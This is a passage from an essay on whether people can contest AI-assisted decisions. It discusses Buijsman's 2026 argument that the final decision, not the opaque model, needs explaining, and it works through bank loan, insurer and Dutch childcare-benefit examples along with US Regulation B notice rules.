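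Both papers rely on reasoning and invented cases rather than trials with real applicants, so they can't show how many people would succeed. Even a successful request for review may not change the decision, as Nick van Terheyden found when a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of his claim.

Huang and Grote also assume that the software decides alone. They recognise that this is often unrealistic, but set aside decisions with a human reviewer because these are harder to contest. A reviewer might misuse a good prediction or correct a bad one, so an applicant would have to find out how the reviewer used the model's output as well as how the model produced it. However, the applicant could also try to persuade the reviewer.

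### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

If a model is difficult to explain, organisations could change what they use it for. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that somebody needs to be able to explain the final decision. The model can remain opaque if that explanation doesn't depend on it.

Buijsman responds to philosophers who think accuracy matters more than explanation. Alex John London, for example, points out that doctors have often used treatments that work without knowing why. Patients could suffer if a hospital insists on an explainable model when an opaque one finds more diseases.

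Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. In other experiments, people have followed AI advice too readily. Organisations also need to know what went wrong to correct mistakes, and an applicant can't dispute the reasoning behind a decision without knowing what it was.

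This argument has a gap, because the explanations that researchers have tested mostly haven't solved the problem. Buijsman admits this but suggests that they failed because they didn't help people understand the models better, and points to a few experiments in which explanations tailored to the task did help. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system produces better decisions despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it based on results alone.

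People also need reasons for decisions so they can plan their lives, argue for their own interests and hold powerful institutions to account. Even if a bank's model made no mistakes, an applicant might reasonably object to not knowing what the bank expected of her.

Buijsman concludes that organisations should give the model a different job instead of having it produce decisions that a person merely checks. In one medical system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the AI suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than stating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then diagnoses the patient from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and a concern from either led to further tests.

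Another example is a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims with high enough scores. The rest go to employees, who assess them without help from the AI. The insurer tells these employees that the claims are complicated and need human attention, and the employees approve many of them. Every rejected claim has been examined by a person who can explain why it was rejected.

The bank could copy this arrangement. Its software would approve everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or less and send the remaining files to employees without showing them the score or the line about debt. The employee who opens the woman's file would read her payslips and decide whether to approve the loan. If the employee refused it, "your repayments take up too much of your salary" would be the employee's own reason, and the woman could dispute it with them. This is an improvement on showing the employee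 "14%" and asking for confirmation.

The model would still influence employees, however. They would soon realise that they see only files the software declined to approve, so they would know that each file's estimated risk was above 10%. The bank could reduce this effect by mixing in some unmarked low-risk files.

A more serious problem is that the software still chooses whose documents a person examines. The woman's neighbour may have the same debts, but if the model gave him 6%, he got his loan without anyone looking at them. The employee can explain why the bank refused her, but not why it refused her when it approved her neighbour, because that depends partly on the model's reasons for treating them differently, which the employee doesn't know. A refused applicant may need to compare her case with an approved one to discover that she was treated unfairly, so approvals may need explaining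 even if nobody contests them, which is Buijsman's reason for thinking they don't.

The Dutch childcare benefits system worked in much the same way. Officials checked only the applications its software scored as riskiest, so families with the same missing signature but lower scores were not checked. Officials there were looking for fraud, while Buijsman's insurer presents the files as difficult cases, so employees might approach them more fairly. But the model would still determine who receives the closest scrutiny. The bank would need to check whether applicants with similar finances had the same chance of automatic approval, whatever their district or nationality.

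In the United States, too, the bank would still have to explain the model's score. Under the commentary on Regulation B, if a score neither approves nor refuses an application and an employee then refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The woman's notice would therefore have to include the factors that kept her score from qualifying for automatic approval and the employee's reasons for refusing her.
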